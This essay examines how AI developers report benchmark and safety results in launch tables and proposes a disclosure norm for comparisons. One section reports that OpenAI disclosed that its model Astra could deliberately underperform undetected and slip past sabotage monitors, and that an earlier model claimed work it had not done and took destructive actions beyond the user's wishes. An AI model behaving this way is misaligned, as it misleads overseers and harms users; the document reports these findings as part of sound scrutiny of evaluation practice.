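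Customers deciding whether to upgrade need to know how a model's safety compares with its predecessor's, but a model can be safer than the last one and still not be safe enough. OpenAI says in its GPT-5 card that it compares the model with its predecessor to show how safety is progressing, and its *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline. Five of the seven main points in the overview of Astra's safety compare the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. One is that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, but the overview doesn't give the number of flags for either model.

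The overview also includes an absolute finding, that Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections as a result. A sensible fixed limit can lead to stronger protections however the previous model scored. xAI's framework allowed the company to release a model that was dishonest in less than half of the cases on MASK, an honesty test. AI Lab Watch objects that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misbehaviour, so passing it would prove very little. A company could publish a limit, human scores and the previous model's score together in three lines of a table.

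### Bad results that companies published

Companies sometimes disclose unflattering safety results promptly. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI listed a decline in "monitorability" among the most important facts about the model. Monitorability is how well people or software can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these conditions were artificial and that, overall, Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor.

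The disclosure was damaging for a company that was advertising "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It also weakens some of the other evidence for that claim, because a model that can hide its intentions may look better in tests than it is. OpenAI also mentioned the decline in monitorability in the text of the announcement, where customers and journalists would see it. But the announcement's table has six rows on alignment and none on monitorability, so it shows only the favourable results.

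Park describes another example from OpenAI, which reported in the GPT-5.6 card that the model sometimes claimed to have done work it hadn't done and took destructive actions beyond what the user wanted. Such disclosures are good evidence that a company publishes some bad news, but they can't show how much it leaves out.

### Reasons for withholding safety results

Security is the strongest reason for withholding details. A detailed account of how testers got around a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same, and some test questions contain dangerous information. STREAM therefore lets a company withhold sensitive details without losing points if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government safety institute, and includes that party's statement about them in the model card. Security doesn't justify withholding the number of questions, the margin of error or the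 scores of human experts.

Companies may also want to protect their tests and methods. A published question can end up in a later model's training data, and methods for getting the best performance out of a model have commercial value. Reed and colleagues suggest these as possible reasons for the gaps they found, not as reasons the companies gave. Publishing one example question, with the sensitive parts blacked out, would reveal little of a long test. Reed and colleagues also recognise that a company may weigh many kinds of evidence together and find it hard to say in advance what would change its conclusion. It could still publish a provisional list of findings that would do so and revise it openly.

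Google justified its 2025 delay by saying that the detailed report would come with the final version of the model. STREAM asks companies to state how long their safety staff had to consider the results before deployment. That statement would have shown whether Google's tests were unfinished or just not written up.

Some information seems to have stayed private for no good reason. The British lawmakers complained that Google wouldn't confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Fortune asked about the letter in August, a spokesperson said that the institute and other outside testers check Google's models and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google could have included this in the April model card, unless the institute's tests came later.

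## How far do selective comparisons mislead readers?

A misleading table does harm only if people believe it and act on it. Some observers think few people do, because everyone knows that companies advertise and because independent testers soon publish their own results. Others think people go on believing the launch numbers.

### Advertising or public record?

Chan's essay on whether readers can trust AI press releases opens with "Of course not." A company about to spend millions on a model can test it on its own work first. Outsiders also do a lot of testing. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes a shared database that had collected more than 200,000 results by May 2026. Rivals have good reason to expose an unfair comparison, so a developer that exaggerates risks embarrassment within days. ARC Prize published a lower score for GPT-6 Astra on the same day that OpenAI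 advertised a higher one. Google's table for Gemini 4 Neon showed it beating the rivals Google had chosen on most rows, but Kan and colleagues ranked it sixth on their own test before the end of the month.

People who worry more about announcements reply that journalists write about a model on launch day, so buyers, investors and officials see the company's numbers. Baack and colleagues point out that announcements now do a job that reviewed papers used to do. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, independent testers' scores "are not the numbers that are most often cited". In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, Reiter adds that a high leaderboard position is worth real money, especially from investors, and that investors and the media want numbers that are easy to interpret. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) lists deployment and policy among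 the decisions that benchmark scores increasingly shape. These claims are plausible, but none of these writers supports them by counting citations or tracing a decision to a table.

Independent results don't always arrive within days, either. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an August review of AI programming, reports that Scale AI had not yet run its own SWE-bench Pro tests on the leading models released in June. Corrections may also fail to persuade people. Kan and colleagues report that some social media users called Neon the best model in the world. The researchers think these opinions mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with, in which case neither Google's table nor the independent tests influenced them much.

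### How accurate are single scores?

Epoch AI checked whether companies overstate their scores on GPQA Diamond. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested itself and compared the developer's published score with its own. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that the company had endorsed.

For each model, Epoch divided the difference between the two scores by the standard error of its own score. For GPT-5 this gives (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 = 0.55, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 59% of the time. Epoch would have called a difference significant if that probability was below 5%, which requires a difference of at least about 1.96 standard errors. The last column of the table gives this threshold in points.

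| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
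| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the eight differences came close to statistical significance, and Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. This is good evidence that developers don't invent their GPQA scores, but it can't rule out small exaggerations, since a developer that overstated its true score by 3 points would probably still have passed. The test is also more lenient than it looks, because Epoch and the developers used the same questions and much of the chance variation counted in the standard error therefore cancels out.

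Six of the seven developers that published their own scores reported higher scores than Epoch did, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. If higher and lower scores were equally likely, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so developers' scores may run slightly high. This would matter only when two models are a point or two apart, which they often are.

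GPQA is also one of the easier benchmarks to run in a standard way, since the model only has to choose an answer. But scores on multiple-choice tests can still vary with the harness used. Batzner and colleagues cite an older Meta model, LLaMA 65B, which has published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for this reason. Epoch acknowledges that its finding may not apply to other benchmarks. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, passed Epoch's check despite its misleading Chatbot Arena rating.

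Studies of more benchmarks suggest larger gaps but are less reliable. A 2026 project from SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, found that self-reported scores were on average 5.0 points higher than independent ones, with no clear difference between American and Chinese companies. The project paired each developer's score with an outside tester's score for the same model and benchmark, and used language models to decide which pairs were comparable. But SPAR's *How We Built This* presents a pair with a 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, which contradicts the 5.0-point average. The project's own audit lists 27 problems with the method, and only 15 benchmarks had enough paired scores. That average therefore deserves little weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

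On SWE-bench Pro, developers report scores of up to 80.0%, while the best results in Scale AI's own tests are about 59% to 61%, according to *Vibe Coding*. Scale hadn't tested the newest models, so some of the 20-point gap is probably real progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites 2024 research for the claim that third-party tests often produce substantially lower scores than developers report. Epoch's finding is compatible with that claim if developers' choices of prompts and harness matter more on other benchmarks than on GPQA.

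A score can be too high even if nobody misreports anything. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting, with many wordings of the instructions for each task. Most published scores were above the median of the researchers' results. They call this "prompt hacking" but stress that it need not be deliberate. A developer may report the score from the wording that worked best during development.

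### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, when most rival models scored around 2%. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch's own result, published on 18 April 2025, was about 10%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's results for o3. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computation, and it tested o3 on 180 problems while Epoch used 290. The different problem sets probably can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's result means that o3 solved at least 45 problems. If Epoch's 290 problems included all of the earlier 180, o3 would have scored at least 15.5% on the larger set even if it had failed every problem that Epoch added.

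The model had also changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that ARC Prize found the released o3 did much worse on its reasoning tests than the version OpenAI had previewed in December. The 25% score OpenAI reported could therefore have been accurate for the December version, which customers never got.

Epoch corrected the number within days of getting the public model, but OpenAI didn't release o3 until mid-April, four months after the headlines. The lower score was still about five times what most rivals had managed in December, so readers who concluded that o3 was far ahead in mathematics were right but overestimated its lead.

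Epoch's own number wasn't final either. In November 2025, Epoch raised its token limit for models tenfold because newer ones kept running out. In June 2026, it corrected or removed faulty problems that made up 42% of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath made the claim harder to trust. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 questions it had commissioned and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. A result on those 50 alone would have been more convincing.

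### Accurate scores in an unfair comparison

A comparison can mislead even if every score in it would pass Epoch's check, because it also depends on which scores and tests the developer chooses. In March 2024, Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with scores that OpenAI had published a year earlier for the original GPT-4. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores, so Anthropic's comparison would have misled readers about how the current models scored. Even so, Chan thought Opus was slightly better than any GPT-4 model in actual use.

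An older example from Google was more misleading. Its PaLM model scored 69.6% on MMLU, against 65% for an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family. But PaLM was substantially worse at coding and mathematics, and it often did worse when asked to reason step by step. According to Chan, people now generally consider PaLM the weaker model for most purposes, so a reader who relied on the MMLU scores would have picked the wrong one.

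The best measurement of how much the choice of tests can affect a model's apparent capability comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. It reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it had set the model up correctly. The results DeepSeek chose to report showed V4 to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but on CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

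CAISI combined its results with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ. CAISI scaled ability so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. Opus 4.6 got 999 points and V4 got 800, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time.

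The gap comes mainly from tests that DeepSeek didn't report. On CAISI's five mathematics and science tests, V4 scored between one point below Opus 4.6 and five points above it. V4 was 14 points behind in hacking, 17 in abstract reasoning and 16 on a private test of translating programs into other languages. DeepSeek's comparison was fair for someone who wanted help with mathematics, but it gave a poor idea of how V4 would do at long tasks with tools.

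CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4 did badly. It still had to decide how to weight them, and it counted each of the five fields equally. In simple averages of the percentages, V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 7.7 points if every field counts equally, but by only 4.8 if every test does. CAISI also says that its scores on one programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers'. Its figure of eight months is therefore also an estimate, though a better one than DeepSeek's figure of two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) goes further than DeepSeek, describing the distance between the best American and Chinese models as "closed almost completely".

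### Evidence from scientific computing and medicine

Researchers in other fields have studied weak comparisons for longer, and some have redone them. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) covers the use of machine learning to solve partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods do. These equations describe things such as the flow of air and water. McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every paper that compared the speed of the two approaches on equations related to fluids. They found 82, and in 76 of them the researchers claimed that machine learning was faster.

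McGreivy and Hakim judged the 76 papers by two rules. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver also runs faster if it can be less precise. The standard method also had to be efficient. In 60 of the 76 papers (79%), the comparison broke at least one rule.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the standard method did better in seven. In one case, a method claimed to be 1,000 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower. The ten weren't a random sample, since the pair mostly chose well-cited papers on simpler problems. But the reruns show that a weak baseline can reverse a result as well as exaggerate it.

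They also found signs that researchers hide losses. In a random sample of 60 papers on a machine-learning method that its users know to be slower than standard solvers, only 12% reported its relative speed anywhere. By contrast, 80% of the 76 papers that claimed a win reported it in the abstract.

In medicine, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed 42 reports of trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with each other. Drug companies had funded 33 of them. The researchers hid the drugs' names and doses in 30 abstracts and asked two doctors, who didn't know the sponsors, which drug each abstract favoured. In 27 of the 30, it was the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had funded them.

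Heres and colleagues then looked for possible causes in the full reports. Some sponsors had allowed doses of a rival's drug high enough to cause more side effects without working better. Others had capped a rival's drug below its most effective dose, or described results in their own drug's favour at length and the rest in a sentence. The reviewers knew who the sponsors were at this stage and couldn't prove that these choices had changed the outcome. They considered most of the problems subtle and didn't accuse the companies of setting out to mislead.

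Much of this applies to AI releases. Giving a rival's model too little reasoning effort or an unsuitable harness is like giving a rival's drug at the wrong dose. McGreivy and Hakim's rules that comparisons should be made at equal cost or equal performance, and should include the strongest rival, also apply to models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes similar evidence from AI research, a reexamination of seven papers that claimed to improve models' reasoning with a certain kind of training. The gains disappeared because the papers had greatly understated how well the models did before the training.

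The percentages from studies of solvers and drug trials don't apply to AI model releases. A standard solver has no company to defend it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can answer an unfair comparison the same day. Few people can repeat a drug trial, which takes patients and months of work, but many can afford to rerun an AI benchmark. OpenAI also published comparisons that Astra lost.

A new AI model should also win most of its comparisons because its rivals are usually older. Newness can't explain why the winner between the same two drugs depended on the sponsor. The same check for AI would compare two models across several companies' tables. On the office-work test AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol in tables from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. But OpenAI was already promoting Astra when it published its table, so it had no reason to make Sol look good. A proper check would need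 many pairs of models and tables published while each company was still promoting its model in the pair.

### Buyers, journalists, researchers and regulators

None of these studies tracked what readers did with an AI company's table. They measured how wrong a reader could be, so claims about the effects on readers' decisions rest mostly on argument.

Of all readers, buyers can do the most to avoid being misled. Chan recommends keeping a set of problems that current models can't solve and trying each new model on them. Someone who bought access to DeepSeek V4 because of DeepSeek's table might still have been happy with it, because CAISI found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. A bad choice matters more when it is hard to reverse. Stoltz and colleagues suggest that customers may get locked in because they have built up prompts that work well with only one company's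 model. No one knows how often announcements lead buyers to choose the wrong model.

Journalists have the least time to check comparisons. The evidence that they pass on unfair ones comes from individual cases, such as the coverage of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, rather than from a count across many launches. Some journalists are sceptical. Fortune (2025) told readers to scrutinise OpenAI's releases very closely because of the FrontierMath affair, but it did so in January 2025, a month after the o3 announcement.

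The errors in published comparisons are better documented for researchers, because others have rerun the experiments. A researcher who takes a baseline from an announcement can repeat any mistake in it in a new paper. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models and check them on their own research task. This takes more work than reading a table, but the results don't depend on which rivals and benchmarks a company chose.

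Regulators face a different problem if they judge a model by how much it improves on earlier ones, as companies often do in their safety documents. A weak test of the older model exaggerates the improvement. If both tests are weak, the new model can look harmless. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* gives an example from part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. But the testing organisation METR had already measured 0.51 for the older model, so how well Anthropic ran the test affected the score ten times as much as which model it tested. A regulator who saw only Anthropic's two scores could not have told how capable the new model was or how much it had improved.

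Government bodies that run their own tests depend less on what companies publish. In its July assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) listed the developer's claims beside its own results. It agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, an American model from the previous December.

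Estimates of how far China lags behind the United States in AI already appear in policy arguments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* credits American restrictions on computing power with a "seven-month lead" and calls for closing the loopholes in them. A politician who believed the lead was two months might conclude that the restrictions had failed, or might just as easily demand stricter ones.

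## What do model cards and reporting standards ask for, and what would close the gaps?

Researchers have proposed many standards for documenting AI models, but most of them cover one model at a time, while a release table compares several. A standard would have to make a company explain five things to prevent the problems in a table like OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra:

- why it chose these rivals
- where each score came from
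- under what conditions each model took the test
- which results it left out
- which facts about the model it withholds

### Model cards and datasheets

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that a trained model come with a one- or two-page document covering its intended use, its training and test data, how its developer measured performance, ethical concerns and known limits. The main aim was to show whether a model works equally well for different people. One example card describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than when it labelled other groups as smiling, and an average score would have hidden this.

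The original model card format calls for comparisons between groups of people, not between competing models. Someone deciding whether to use a smile detector, for example, mostly needs to know which groups it fails on. A developer could complete such a card for a modern language model without mentioning a rival, and if it included rivals' scores, the format wouldn't require it to give their source.

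Datasheets for datasets, which Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, are named after the documents that come with electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what people should use it for and who maintains it. A good datasheet for a benchmark could warn readers about faulty questions or public answers, but it wouldn't cover the models tested on it.

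Türkoğlu credits both formats with making documentation an explicit part of research. But he points out that a developer can fill in every item and still leave readers unable to judge whether the new parts of a model improve it.

Many developers don't fill in every item. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Most models with many downloads had a card, but some cards were far more informative than others. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. They most often left out the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Readers need the evaluation section to compare models.

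Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding a card was moderately correlated with a rise in weekly downloads. If the cards caused the rise, developers have a selfish reason to write them. But more downloads don't show that people understood the models better.

A smaller, more recent study reached a different result on evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from the same site and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them, along with the architecture and the computing power the model needs. About 65% included safety evaluations and about 60% listed uses to avoid, often with little detail. Only about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand the model's inner workings. The two studies may differ on evaluation because they chose different cards. With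 only 100 cards, the newer study is weak evidence of a general improvement.

Even when a model card includes the information, it can be hard to find. The 100 cards used 947 different section titles. Advice on using the model appeared under 97 different titles, and evaluation under 52. A program that collects test results from these cards would first have to work out which sections contain them.

Researchers have also described model cards more than they have checked them against a standard. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) notes that three earlier studies of card content, on topics such as ethics, bias and licences, didn't compare the cards with any AI guidelines. It therefore examined ten cards, half of them from cards the earlier studies had praised.

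### Three newer proposals

Mamirov and colleagues scored documentation out of 100, using a list of items based on the documentation rules in the European Union's AI Act and on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They report 23 items, but their published table has 36, in eight sections. The sections on severe risks and safety tests are together worth 45 points. For each item, software searches the web, and three language models vote on whether the information is detailed, merely mentioned or absent.

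Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3, so checking documentation can be very cheap. The models lost the most points on deception, 148 of a possible 200 (four for each model). They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations and 116 of 200 on child safety.

None of the 36 items concerns a model's ordinary benchmark scores or its rivals. A company could publish a misleading comparison table and still get 100 points. It could also withhold the architecture, training data, data processing and hardware, and still get 81. Developers at the top of the ranking, including xAI, reached about 80%. In the same year, Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 out of 100 on their transparency index. The two projects count different things and grade them differently, but a company with such different transparency scores could advertise only the higher one.

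A more useful idea in the same paper is that developers should also publish their documentation as a machine-readable file with exact benchmark names. Anyone could then search hundreds of release tables for copied scores, which Marie had to do by eye for four companies.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, come closest to a standard for comparisons. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed 12 people who work with test results, and built a public database that displays results from many sources in one format. The database identifies the exact test behind each score. For example, it traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to one part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

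The database flags four kinds of problem: missing settings needed to repeat the test, thin documentation of the benchmark, scores that come only from the developer, and scores that differ between testers or setups. It names the missing settings for specialists and gives other readers a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Reuel and colleagues checked which settings were reported in a database of 101,955 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing from 96.5% of the results, most often the limit on how much text the model could produce. Results from tests of agents never included the plan or the limits of the test. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outside tester. The outside testers' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries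 included none.

These figures may understate how much developers disclose. The database takes its results from leaderboards, other testers' files and volunteers, so it could have missed a setting that a company gave in a footnote. A rate of exactly zero makes this explanation more likely. Even so, a reader who looks up a score in the obvious places usually won't find how the developer got it.

Independent confirmation was also rare, since 98.2% of the combinations had a score from only one party. Scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 7.2% of the combinations that several parties had reported, but in 94 of the 181 cases (51.9%) where different organisations had reported the same metric. The threshold does not account for chance, which matters on small tests. On a test with 20 tasks, two lucky successes raise a score by 10 points.

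Türkoğlu's proposal is the shortest. It consists of seven rules for the reports that accompany new models:

1. For every part presented as new, compare the model with and without it, or admit that nobody ran this comparison.
2. Report several runs, or say that there was only one.
3. Rerun the comparison models in a single setup, and mark any copied scores.
4. Give outsiders a way to test the model, and report any tests they have done.
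5. Disclose the training data mixture, the amount of training text and the compute.
6. Separate new parts from borrowed ones, credit the source and include the usual name of anything renamed.
7. Describe how the code differs from that of the most similar open model.

The first five rules match five items that Türkoğlu counted in 40 technical reports. No report met more than three, and 24 met none. The reports on OLMoE and Mistral 7B fail in nearly opposite ways. OLMoE's developers tested every claimed improvement, ran all the evaluations themselves and disclosed how they trained the model, but didn't report the number of runs or any outside evaluation. Mistral's developers reran every rival model and mentioned an independent human evaluation, but didn't disclose the training data or compute.

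A single sentence can be enough to satisfy the rule about code. For example, in one widely used software library, the attention code of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from that of Meta's Llama by two added lines and two changed ones, plus an optional switch that is off by default. From this description, a researcher can see which change to test, but not whether it helps. Such a description is of little use for closed models, because outsiders can't see their code.

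Several of the rules let a developer who hasn't done the work say so in one sentence. Adding that sentence requires no extra computation, but Türkoğlu accepts that a claim marked as untested looks weaker, which gives developers a reason to omit the disclosure. He also admits that his study contains no evidence that the rules would improve reports.

### What the standards leave out

The table shows how far each standard would make a company explain the five things listed at the start.

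| Standard | Choice of rivals | Source of each score | Test conditions | Results left out | Facts withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | no | no | partly | no | partly |
| Datasheets | no | no | no | no | only about data |
| AI Transparency Atlas | no | no | no | no | partly |
| Evaluation Cards | no | **yes** | **yes** | partly | only about the test |
| Türkoğlu's seven rules | no | **yes** | partly | only for tests of new parts | **yes** |

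No standard in the table asks companies to explain why they chose particular rival models for comparison, and none requires a full account of unpublished results. STREAM, the standard for chemistry and biology safety tests, asks for more detail on test conditions than most of the others, but it was not written for tables comparing rival models.

Reuel and colleagues come closest to addressing unpublished results. They include a field for a link to a preregistration, which is a plan that a tester publishes before running a test. Readers could compare the plan with the published results to see what was missing, but the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the database.

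These gaps probably exist because the standards apply to a model, a dataset or a single score. Selection happens when a company puts scores together in a table. Google could have documented every number in its Gemini 4 Neon table perfectly, and the table would still have omitted the two rivals that did better on an independent test.

### A short disclosure norm

The six rules below combine ideas from Türkoğlu, Reuel and colleagues and ARC Prize's testing policy, with two additions to address the gaps in the table. Nobody has adopted them as a set. They would apply to any company that publishes a table comparing its new model with competitors' models.

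1. **Rivals.** Include the company's previous model and the highest-ranked public model from each of the three leading rival developers. Use a named independent index as it stood two weeks before launch. More rivals are welcome.
2. **Sources.** Mark every score as rerun or copied, and name the source of each copied score.
3. **Conditions.** State the harness, reasoning effort and number of attempts for every model, and choose the effort level in the same way for all of them.
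4. **Blanks.** Give a reason for every empty cell.
5. **Benchmarks.** With each release, publish the list of benchmarks for the next one. Report all of them, mark any that were added later, and state how many other results remain unpublished.
6. **Withheld facts.** Say whether the company discloses the parameter count, training compute, amount of training text, data mixture and overlap with test questions. Name the ones it withholds.

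A rule is worth having if outsiders can check it, it puts little burden on companies, and they can't easily get around it. No rule here meets all three criteria.

| Rule | Can an outsider check it? | Cost to the company | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | yes, from a saved copy of the index | tests or copied scores for perhaps one more model | pick a favourable index |
| Sources | copied scores yes, reruns only by repeating them | almost none | rerun a rival in a setup that doesn't suit it |
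| Conditions | yes, if the harness is public | little, since the testers know the settings | describe the harness vaguely |
| Blanks | sometimes | about an hour of work | write "not tested" everywhere |
| Benchmarks | the list yes, the number of unpublished results no | running some outdated tests | train the model for the listed tests |
| Withheld facts | only that the statement exists | none | call everything confidential |

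The rule on rivals needs a cutoff date because companies release models close together. ARC Prize's *Results* page dates Claude Fable 5.1 to 1 September and Gemini 3.8 Flash to 2 September, and OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. Two weeks before that launch, the best public Claude model was Opus 5, going by the index scores in OpenAI's table, and Google's newest model was Gemini 3.7 Flash. Comparing Astra with those older models would have met the rule for Anthropic and Google, but OpenAI would also have needed a model from a third developer, because its table covers only those two companies. The rule would have changed Anthropic's table for Opus 5.5 more, because that table included no rivals.

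A company could still gain by choosing the index that favors its model. To prevent this, it should keep the same index from one release to the next and give the version number, since a revision can put several points between two models that were tied. A company that wants to compare models of the same price could add a second table, labeled as a same-price comparison.

Adding one more rival to a comparison needn't cost much. At Artificial Analysis's average cost for Astra, 40 benchmarks of 200 tasks each would cost about $26,000. Long tests are more expensive. At list prices, the twelve runs in ARC Prize's test of Astra add up to about $358,500 for a single benchmark. The norm therefore lets companies copy scores as long as they mark them as copied. Türkoğlu's preference for reruns makes sense when the test is cheap, but a copied score can be better if a single outside tester measured every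 model.

Labeling each score with its source would have taken almost no effort and prevented some confusion. On AutomationBench, OpenAI printed the same score for Opus 5 as Anthropic did, about half the score Meta printed for it. With a label such as "copied from Anthropic", readers would have known whose test conditions to look up. Labels can't stop a company from running a rival's model badly, so if the rival has published a much higher score, the company should print that score alongside its own result.

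ARC Prize's policy shows that even a small nonprofit can report test conditions well. ARC Prize publishes its software, the settings for each model and replays of the games. It runs each test once, without averaging, and promises to disclose and explain any reasoning level it leaves out. But its *Results* page gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per entry and doesn't name the harness. The page lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and Opus 5 at 30.16%, which is much the same unequal comparison that OpenAI published. A label has to be next to the score, because many readers won't open a second page to find it.

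OpenAI left 89 of the 160 cells for rival scores in the Astra table empty and gave a reason for six of them. It could explain the other 83 by putting a letter in each cell and a key below the table: R for refusals, P for no published score, A for no access, T for not tested, and W for tested but withheld. Few companies would print a W. But a company that prints a T after running the test is making a false statement, which is riskier than leaving the cell empty because employees know which tests were run and one of them might reveal it.

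The rule on benchmarks addresses the biggest gap and is the hardest to get right. In the earlier example of two equally good models, a company showed an average lead of 1.9 points by publishing the best eight of 20 results. If it had to name eight tests in advance, its expected lead on those would be zero. If it then added the best four of the other twelve results, those four would show an average lead of about 2 points, and the average lead over all the published tests would be about 0.7. Readers could exclude the four added results if they could see which ones they were.

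A company has to publish the list of tests it will report before the new model exists. Otherwise it could run every test first and then commit to the ones on which its model came out ahead. But with an early list, the company's engineers know which tests to train for. Private tests run by outsiders would reduce this problem and should make up at least part of the list. When a listed test turns out to be faulty, as SWE-bench Verified did, the company should report the score once more and explain the fault beside it.

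A company can satisfy the rule on withheld facts without disclosing any of them. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 would have met most of the rule by listing what the company kept secret. Still, as Türkoğlu argues, readers can use such a list to see which parts of a comparison they can't check, instead of having to guess. The overlap between training data and test questions is the most valuable item on the list because it bears directly on the scores in the table.

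If companies would accept only three of the rules, the best choice would be the rules on sources, conditions and blanks. These take little work to follow, and they apply to numbers that rivals and testers are already checking. The rules on rivals and benchmarks would do more to reduce selective reporting, but companies have more to lose from them.

### The ARC-AGI-3 row, corrected

OpenAI's row for ARC-AGI-3 has three scores, three dashes and a two-sentence footnote. The table below shows that row rewritten to follow the norm, using scores ARC Prize had listed by late November 2026. "P" means ARC Prize had published no score for that setup.

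| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scores as OpenAI printed them* | 99.9% | 30.2% | 7.8% | – | – | – |
| Standard harness | **62.7%** (max effort) | 30.2% (high effort) | 7.8% (effort not stated) | P | P | P |
| Provider Adapter | **99.9%** (high effort) | P | P | P | P | P |
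| Harness not stated | | | | 35.0% | | |

The footnote would also have to change. A version that follows the norm could read:

> All scores are copied from ARC Prize and come from one run per setting. Astra's scores are the best of six effort levels, while ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort. At high effort with the standard harness, Astra scored 54.8%. Only ARC Prize can run the semi-private games. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's harness.

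This is longer than OpenAI's footnote, but it fits in a few lines. The table still includes the 99.9%, so OpenAI can advertise it. Readers can now compare Astra with Opus 5 and Sol in the standard row and see that the Provider Adapter row contains no rival.

If the score for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from the standard harness, Gemini was the strongest rival with a score, and Astra's lead falls from 32.5 points to 27.7. If it comes from the Provider Adapter, Astra was far ahead. OpenAI probably isn't to blame for the dash, since Google had released the model only a day earlier and ARC Prize may not have finished its test. If so, a "P" in the cell would have made that clear.

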